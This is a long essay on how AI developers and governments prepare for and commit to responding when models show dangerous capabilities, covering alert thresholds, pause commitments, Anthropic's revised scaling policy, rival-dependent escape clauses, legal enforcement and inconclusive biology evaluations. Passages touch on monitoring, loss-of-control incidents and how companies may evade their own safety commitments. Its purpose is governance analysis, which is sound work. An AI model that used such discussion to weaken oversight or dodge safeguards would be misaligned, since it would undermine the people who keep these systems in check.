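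Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, answered that question with a randomised trial in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Households received about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. In each country, some received the money within days of the flood's peak and others a month to six weeks later. In the first few weeks, the early group scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of food consumption and showed fewer signs of depression. Once the second group was paid, the two groups did about equally well. Early cash therefore slightly reduced hunger and distress at first, without leaving people worse off later.

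The trial did not measure the downside of false alarms. The floods came in both countries, and WFP had selected all the recipients beforehand, so Christian and colleagues could not compare how accurately early and late aid reaches the people who need it. Cash does some good even if no flood comes, because the recipients are poor. AI developers cannot count on a similar benefit from an unnecessary delay, so they have reason to tolerate fewer false alarms than an aid agency facing the same potential loss.

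### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) often has to act before anyone knows how deadly or contagious a disease is. Under its governing rules, the International Health Regulations, early notification follows a simple test, and declaring an emergency is a separate step that requires judgment.

The test appears in Annex 2 of the regulations. A government that detects a worrying health event asks four questions:

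- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, even if it has not yet identified the cause. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype requires notification regardless of the answers.

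WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who does not have to follow its advice. When the committee split over the new coronavirus in January 2020, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited a week before declaring an emergency. In July 2022, he declared one over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

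Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for communicable diseases that need a stronger international response. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because a high risk is enough, the director-general can act on a forecast. Some governments also wanted an intermediate alert below the level of an emergency, but the final text does not include one. The regulations still lack a public warning for events that are worrying but not yet extraordinary, when a small first step would be most useful.

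AI developers could use a two-out-of-four test to decide when to tell a government about a worrying model. The four questions might be whether the model has crossed an alert threshold, whether the result surprised the company, whether people outside the company can use the model, and whether rival models probably have the same ability. If the answer to any two were yes, the company would have to report within a day, without anyone first having to agree that the model was dangerous.

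### What an AI developer needs to have ready

The company first needs safeguards that it has already built and tested. If they do not exist when a model crosses its threshold, the company can only stop or continue without them. Stopping is the most expensive step in the plan, so the company will be tempted to decide that the evidence is not strong enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much readiness can vary within one company. In the version that took effect in February, Anthropic could address its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons largely with protections it already had, including filters, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. For models that could automate research, it planned ambitious security projects and a system for logging and analysing all critical development activity. For that threshold, it also advised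 the whole industry to have, among other things, security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. A model could cross the threshold before Anthropic achieves its roadmap goals, which are not firm commitments.

The company also needs to name who can order each step. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. A plan should also name a deputy and set a deadline, and the cheaper steps should begin automatically if neither person has decided by then. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recommend written procedures that list each forecast level, the action it requires, the cost and who is responsible. Staff then take that action every time the forecast reaches that level, without debating it again.

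Rehearsals show whether people and systems can do what the plan requires. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised procedures for pausing training, responding to a theft of model weights and dealing with severe jailbreaks, along with exercises to practise them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, by contrast, said the company would draw up a response plan after a model reached the warning level. This lets the company fit the plan to the test results, but planning then uses up part of the safety margin.

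A useful rehearsal of a halt would involve stopping a real training run, saving the partly trained model, checking that no copy was still running and then restarting the run. The company would learn how long each stage takes and what the interruption costs, and could then replace the guessed cost in its own version of the table with the measured one.

Finally, staff need a list of what may continue during a halt, which would normally include investigating the alarm, repairing safeguards and serving customers who use older models. Without one, an order to stop everything could shut down the monitoring that the company needs most, or managers might hesitate to give the order. A halt can also cover only one kind of training, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. But a long list of exceptions can let dangerous work continue under another name, and Amodei's proposed exemption for safety research has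 this problem. Someone outside the team that wants to continue should therefore settle disputed cases.

The first version of the plan does not have to be perfect. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by trying an early version, finding its problems and improving it. But a company may get very little practice with emergency responses before a real emergency. Drills and early steps that take little effort can provide that practice, which is another reason to set low thresholds for them.

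### What governments can prepare

Governments need plans too, because a dangerous model may affect people whom its developer cannot protect. So far, they have made the most progress on reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also sets shorter deadlines for some incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

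Proposals from 2025 go beyond reporting. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to federal playbooks for responding to cyberattacks and to standards for incident response teams. A RAND Europe report on incidents where humans lose control of an AI system divided emergency preparation into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It treated these as joint work for governments and developers, which makes sense because a developer may see the warning signs first but cannot alert every hospital or power company.

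The British rainfall alerts showed that a report reaching an emergency office at night is of little use if the official on duty does not know what to do with it. A plan should specify which reports lead to a telephone call, which bring in technical experts and which prompt a request or order to restrict a model. It should also cover cases where the developer cannot withdraw the model because someone has stolen or published the weights. Officials would then have to protect the likely targets, for example by helping hospitals fix security flaws in their computers or asking companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. They can arrange the contacts, legal powers and emergency money for this before they know which model will cause the problem. The conditions for releasing the money need as much care as the amount. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, for example, paid nothing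 for Covid-19 until the disease had spread around the world.

### A readiness checklist

Outsiders can judge whether a response is ready without determining how dangerous the model is. They need evidence that each part of the response works, because a written plan can describe safeguards, contacts and powers that do not yet exist.

| Question | Evidence of readiness |
|---|---|
| Does every step have its own trigger? | Written conditions, with the cheapest steps starting first |
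| Do the safeguards exist? | Recent results from people who tried to get round them |
| Can staff finish each step in time? | Measured completion times that are shorter than the expected warning |
| Who gives the order? | A named person, a deputy, a deadline and a default |
| Who pays? | A budget that includes the expected false alarms |
| Can the company halt training? | The date, duration and problems of the last rehearsal |
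| What may continue? | A short list, and an independent person to settle disputes |
| Who outside the company must know? | A contact list that staff have recently tested |

An auditor could also choose one of the cheaper steps without notice and ask the staff on duty to carry it out that day.

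## Making the commitment hold and allowing for exceptions

A company can have its safeguards, staff and procedures ready and still decide, on the day a trigger is met, that it would rather not act. That may be right if something has happened that nobody foresaw when the company made its commitment. But the company may have learned nothing new, and simply like the commitment less now that it has to keep it. A good commitment makes it hard for the company to back out for convenience, but allows an exception when keeping the commitment has become harmful.

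### Why a sensible promise may not be kept

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz described one way this happens. People tend to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a company counts all future costs and benefits at half their value. A pause next year would cost 8 and avert a loss of 12 the year after. Today both are in the future, so the company compares 4 with 6 and promises to pause. A year later the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts for half. The company now compares 8 with 6 and breaks its promise, although nothing about the model or the danger has changed.

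Strotz saw two remedies for people who know they tend to abandon their plans. They can bind themselves beforehand, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, or they can adopt only plans they will carry out. An AI company would have to either give someone else the power to enforce the pause or promise less.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that plans can also fail when nobody is short-sighted. In one of their examples, the government does not want anyone to build on a flood plain. If people believed that it would never pay for dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once there are enough houses, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government does what is best in the circumstances each time, but the result is worse than if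 it had been unable to change its mind.

The same thing can happen inside an AI company. If engineers believe a missing safeguard will stop a launch, they will build the safeguard in time and the company will not have to pause. If they expect managers to launch anyway, they will work on something else. The managers will then have a finished model and no safeguard, and releasing the model may look better than a long delay. A credible threat to pause is therefore less disruptive than it seems, because most of its benefit comes without a pause.

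The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised a different difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive the money before you are due to drink, and you may keep it even if you change your mind. So you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, and because you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since they also need a reason for the act itself.

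An AI company also gets much of the benefit of a promise before having to keep it. A commitment to pause can attract cautious staff, reassure customers and persuade lawmakers to hold off. Managers who expect that pausing alone will do no good can still publish the promise, but they cannot sincerely intend to keep it. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, however, while a pause might prevent a catastrophe, so the puzzle applies only to the extent that managers think a pause by one company would be useless.

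Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has adopted it. He called this resolute choice. Resolute people can carry out good plans without using resources to bind themselves, but people who decide afresh at every step have to use those resources or give up many of the plans. Critics reply that a past decision is no reason to do something pointless today.

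McClennen did not ask people to stick to a plan after events they had not foreseen. When a company drops a promise, outsiders can therefore ask whether it foresaw the difficulty when it made the promise. METR's first post on these policies discussed the danger that careless rivals would rush ahead of careful companies, so competition alone is not an unforeseen event that would excuse a company. But a company's managers and owners change, so outsiders have less reason to rely on its resolve than on a person's.

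### Rules that can be broken at a price

A commitment works better with some room for exceptions, because some emergencies are unforeseeable. Susanne Lohmann studied this compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government lets a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does set interest rates, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. She found that the best penalty is greater than zero but finite. In ordinary times, the government leaves the banker alone. In an extreme crisis, it would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, changes policy just enough to avoid being overruled.

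An invented example shows why the price matters. Suppose a commitment to pause applies ten times. In nine cases, society would gain 5 from a pause and the company would lose 2. In the tenth, defenders urgently need the new model to stop an attack, so society would lose 20 from a pause and the company would lose 10.

| Rule | Nine ordinary cases | The emergency | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
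| No exceptions | The company pauses: 45 | It pauses: −20 | 25 |
| Free discretion | It skips every pause: 0 | It skips the pause: 0 | 0 |
| Escape clause that costs 5 to use | It pauses: 45 | It skips the pause and pays: −5 | 40 |

Suppose skipping a pause is worth 2 to the company in ordinary cases and 10 in an emergency. Any penalty between 2 and 10 for using the exception clause would then limit its use to the emergency. With a penalty below 2 the company would skip every pause, and with one above 10 it would never use the clause. If competition raised the value of skipping an ordinary pause from 2 to 6, a penalty of 5 would no longer be enough, so the penalty has to keep up with the commercial stakes.

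The company's reasons may also be impossible to check. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) through the example of a person who wants to save but expects both real needs and temptations to spend. Only that person can tell them apart, so a rule that allows spending "when necessary" would be useless. They found that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a minimum amount of saving, with complete freedom above it. The equivalent for an AI company would be a set of safeguards that it may never drop, whatever reason it gives, and discretion about anything stricter.

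### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

The US Federal Reserve once tied its policy to a published number and then withdrew the number as the economy approached it. By December 2012, the Fed had kept its main interest rate close to zero for four years. It wanted people to believe the rate would stay low, because businesses borrow and invest more if they expect cheap credit to last. It had been naming a date until which it expected to keep the rate low, most recently mid-2015, but people couldn't tell from a date what the Fed would do if the economy recovered early.

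On 12 December 2012, the Fed replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, forecast inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5 percent, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable. The chairman, Ben Bernanke, stressed that these were thresholds and not triggers. If unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, the Fed would start to consider raising the rate, but it had not committed to doing so by any particular time.

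Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed had expected, from 7.9 percent in January 2013 to 6.7 percent that December. Part of the fall came from people who had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The unemployment rate was therefore approaching the threshold while the recovery it was meant to measure lagged behind. In December 2013, the Fed announced that it would probably keep its interest rate near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment still at 6.7 percent, it dropped the threshold and promised to consider a wide range of information instead. It added that its intentions had not changed. Committee member Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the new wording, partly because he thought it would create uncertainty about policy.

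Unemployment went below 6.5 percent the next month. The Fed did not raise the rate until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

The Fed kept its promise not to raise the rate early. The threshold was probably useful while it was far away, because it gave investors information about the Fed's priorities that a date could not. But as it came closer, a single number became a poor summary of the economy, and the people who had chosen it were free to replace it. An AI developer that adopted the Fed's distinction would take a bigger risk, because the Fed used its threshold to avoid acting too soon, whereas a capability threshold is meant to keep a company from acting too late. If crossing it leads only to a discussion, nothing protects the public during that discussion.

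### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's May 2025 policy still firmly committed the company to act if a model needed stronger protections that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users and substitute a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also check models during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If one became as capable as the model that needed better security, Anthropic would stop training it until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

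The same policy had an escape clause, in a footnote on amendments. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

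Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this arrangement with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". Under the old policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk, and that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research.

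The promise to delay remains in an appendix, but it covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Whether it applies also depends on Anthropic's rivals.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
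| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out and describes the situation Anthropic considers likely. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

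Anthropic has replaced its general promise to pause with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the danger that rivals already pose, they also need the consent of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must then compare itself with those rivals in the report, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

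This is still an escape clause that carries obligations, but the default has changed. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to pause unless it invoked an exception, whereas the current policy allows it to continue unless it has good evidence that a condition for delay is met.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the ambiguity of its thresholds had weakened the public case for industry-wide action, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had considered defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet,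 but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to rewrite the policy before its models reached the levels that would require those safeguards.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting and had pushed for it for about a year. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is franker than the company's announcement. He wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and create agreement about the risks, and he never thought their main purpose was to make one company pause. In his view, ambitious but achievable goals serve these aims best. The goal of resisting jailbreaks in weapons-related requests met that standard, and many teams at Anthropic cooperated to reach it. The later security goals did not, so staff could only gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements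 and hope the deadline was far away.

Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Admitting that a model had crossed one could have forced a pause lasting years, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the more people stand to lose from a finding, the less anyone can trust them when they decide against it. A policy that requires only an honest description of the risk reduces this pressure.

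That argument equally supports letting someone outside the company make the finding. Karnofsky worries that independent reviewers would see very sensitive information and could publish an unfair verdict that the company would struggle to answer without revealing secrets. He adds that suitable organisations are hard to find, partly because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety and may give money to the nonprofits that could do the work. He still wants outside reviews as soon as possible, and attributes the late deadline for making them compulsory partly to limited time.

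Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would help. He expects a long period when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then would look alarmist, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances that would justify pausing alone, but they depend on the politics and evidence at the time, and he doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

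METR's original escape clause was supposed to do some good when a company invoked it, because the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that nobody would react, and that other developers would learn only that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. He may be right about the reaction, but a public admission hurts the company even if governments ignore it, which discourages the company from using the clause lightly.

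### What the critics objected to

Many readers had understood the old policy as a promise. Williams and Freund, giving their own views in the GovAI commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the first version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was among those who criticised the change in comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that none of them had said it depended on what other companies did.

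A more basic objection in the same discussion is that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another commenter said the change broke a promise on which people had based their careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. He pointed out that his own essays had always discussed escape clauses. He answered the charge that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time by saying that this revision had taken a year of hard work.

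A year of internal debate is a real obstacle, but only people inside Anthropic had to overcome it. The critics are right that outsiders had no way to hold the company to its word. Their claim that the old promise was unconditional is weaker, because the text included the exception. But Anthropic had put the exception where few readers would look, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

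In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up firm commitments and will now release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. But he would rather see a company break a commitment openly than break it silently later or quietly change the policy just before a release. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because people could examine the new policy before Anthropic had a dangerous model waiting for release.

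Karnofsky acknowledged that regulators could conclude from the change either that companies' statements about safety are empty or that the companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps a general commitment to safeguards but allows the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

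The burden of proof here is quite different from that in Anthropic's appendix. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot tell what its rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it cannot tell. This matters because companies are usually uncertain about their rivals. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' protections are, or what their models can do while still in training or internal use. He gives this as a reason against promising to pause whenever Anthropic lacks evidence that its rivals are safe, since that promise could bind the company to a burdensome pause that nobody thinks is wise.

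A company can learn something by trying to jailbreak a rival's released product, but this does not show how well the rival protects the model's weights, what the model can do without its filters, or whether the rival has a stronger, unannounced model. Companies also have a motive to believe the worst about each other, because the belief permits them to do what is profitable.

OpenAI's condition that it must remain safer than its rival limits the damage, but only relative to that rival. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could settle just above the least careful company, which would then set the standard for all of them. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. A minimum standard, of the kind that Amador and his co-authors recommend for savers, would be safer than a clause that depends entirely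 on comparisons. If companies want to keep the comparisons, an independent body with access to every company should make them.

### What can bind a company

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can appoint a majority of the board, so its influence goes beyond consultation. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But the company does not have to announce a policy change before the day it takes effect. A notice period of a few months would burden the company little and would give employees and outsiders time to object.

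Outside reviewers can embarrass a company but cannot stop it. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information from it that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they have 30 days to publish their comments. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants could notice a crossed threshold or an abandoned safeguard much sooner, but they would still depend on someone else to act on their reports.

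Employees can also help hold a company to its commitment. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and must show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. These measures make it harder to break the policy secretly, but they don't protect against a change the board has approved.

A law can add a penalty for breaking a commitment. California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, a fine that small would almost certainly not stop a company from skipping an ordinary pause. A developer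 may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic handles legal requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the policy may therefore have no legal force in California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in a similar way, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have put a trigger in the law itself. The final version does not contain that ban.

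The European Union combines the two approaches. Its AI Act sets a fixed threshold: a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter define their own levels of acceptable risk and commit to holding back or withdrawing a model that exceeds them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a large company, these penalties are far more serious than California's.

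US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This trigger for testing would apply regardless of what a company's own framework contained.

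| Mechanism | Who sets the trigger | What happens if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Board and trust | The company | They can refuse approval or replace managers |
| Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators | The company, unless a law sets one | They can report it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company | Fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The law for who is covered, the company for acceptable risk | Large fines, restriction or withdrawal |
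| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Congress | Daily penalties and a ban on deployment |

Laws that enforce a company's own triggers can draw on its knowledge of its models, but they also give it a reason to promise less, because violations of precise, demanding thresholds are easier to catch than violations of vague ones. Company lawyers would then recommend Strotz's second remedy, which is to adopt only plans that one will carry out. A trigger written into law avoids this problem, but legislators have to choose something officials can check, such as computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. The most sensible approach combines a modest legal minimum for every developer with enforcement of any stricter promises a company chooses to make. Lawmakers could strengthen it by requiring a waiting period before any weakening of those promises takes effect.

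### A delay that no trigger required

On 30 November 2026, the same day that Amodei proposed waiting periods, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining. No incident had forced the delay, and no trigger in the company's policy required it. But in April, Anthropic had added to the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its appendix on competitors did not require a delay.

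The delay is evidence against the fear that a company without a binding promise will always press ahead. It also shows an advantage of discretion: managers who can use their overall judgment do not have to wait for a model to cross a threshold that may be badly worded or set too high. Karnofsky predicted in February that this sort of policy would not cause any frontier company to slow down significantly. The delay does not contradict his prediction, because the policy did not cause it.

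But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay in advance. A rival could not have agreed to match it, and a government could not have relied on it instead of making a rule. The policy also sets no condition for resuming pretraining, so the company can end the delay at its own discretion. And a company that stops voluntarily can choose a time when stopping does little harm to its business. The promise to pause was meant for when a model looks dangerous, a competitor is close and a delay would do the company serious commercial harm, and one voluntary delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

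## Deciding on test results that do not settle the question

If a company finds that the evidence is too weak, it can avoid acting on a commitment without breaking it. Whether it may do so depends on who has the burden of proof, because that determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. When it is, a criminal court acquits because the prosecution has to prove guilt, while a medicines regulator rejects the drug because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe.

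### Two burdens of proof

A framework can require safeguards only after someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or require them until someone has shown that it is not. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which is now common for the most capable models. The second rule requires enough evidence to bring the probability of danger below the action threshold, rather than certainty that the model is safe.

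The rules also affect companies' incentives to test. A company that must apply safeguards only once danger is proven gains nothing commercially from looking hard for it. If safeguards are required until the danger is ruled out, the company can avoid their cost only by testing, but it also has a reason to choose tests so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them.

From October 2024 until the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Read literally, OpenAI's 2025 framework leans toward not requiring safeguards when results are inconclusive, because it attaches them to models that reach the High or Critical level. In practice, OpenAI has applied those safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached the level in question. At Google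 DeepMind, a model that passes an alert threshold triggers a response plan, and the full safeguards are due when a model reaches the critical capability level itself.

### Safeguards applied as a precaution

All three companies have acted on inconclusive evidence. The table is based on what they published with each release, and the last column shows what they found afterwards.

| Model | Evidence | Action | Later finding |
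|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first half of 2025) | Cybersecurity results above the alert threshold | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards | Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold in November 2025, but not the critical capability level |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | People planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as without it, and Anthropic could not rule out the threshold | Filters on weapons requests and tighter security for the weights | Anthropic was still unsure in February 2026 whether its models had passed the threshold |
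| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | OpenAI treated it as High and added the matching safeguards | In September 2026, OpenAI still classed its newest model as High in biology only as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Enough technical knowledge about weapons of mass destruction to pass the alert threshold | Precautionary safeguards and further tests | Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical capability level |
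| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | No definitive evidence that it had reached High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could not rule it out | More monitoring, and checks on users who wanted help with advanced security work | OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and GPT-6 Astra at Critical |

OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity less than seven months after it first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but starting early gave OpenAI several releases to improve its safeguards before it had a model that clearly needed them, time it would have lost by waiting for proof.

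In biology, Anthropic still had no firm answer nine months after it first took precautions, and OpenAI had none after more than a year. The question is harder to settle in biology than in cybersecurity, mostly because a developer can safely let a model attack real software inside a closed laboratory to see whether the attack works, but cannot ask a novice to make a real weapon.

### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

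A model is in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity" when it passes the quick tests but nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how wide this zone has become. Astra scored 56 percent on a test of 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, while 36 virologists averaged 22 percent in an earlier study. Astra is evidently better than most specialists at finding the mistake in a written description, but a novice in a laboratory may not notice the detail that the description would need to include.

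OpenAI used four such tests to decide whether Astra had reached the High level, which concerns help for novices, and compared each score with a mark based on human experts' performance. Astra beat three of the four marks, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. Astra also refused many questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating what the model knew. On one test, this raised the score from 63 to 90 percent, past the mark of 80. A company looking for proof of danger would have had no reason to score refusals that way. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change that decision.

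For the Critical level, which includes helping experts to develop new threats, OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments, such as how a mutation would change a protein's activity. Astra fell short of all four marks, and OpenAI decided that the model did not need the stricter safeguards. Its closest result was 0.53 against a mark of 0.60, and the previous model had scored almost exactly the same. These results are reasonable evidence, but OpenAI called the marks preliminary, and it set them for three of the tests with the help of a survey of 14 experts. OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is capable.

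Specialists outside the company had the same difficulty. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave one of Astra's answers full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, but its own experts were then unsure whether the method would work in practice.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the kind of experiment that the quick tests substitute for. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic code.

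Four of the 77 people who had AI completed the whole sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who did not have it (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

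Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can point out that models that did very well on written tests made no visible difference to how many people finished the work, which was the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Someone who is worried can cite the estimate of 1.4 and argue that small gains could compound. If a weapon required three independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial did not find such an effect on the full sequence, but nine successes in total are far too few to exclude it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

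The models also date from the middle of 2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding a beginner.

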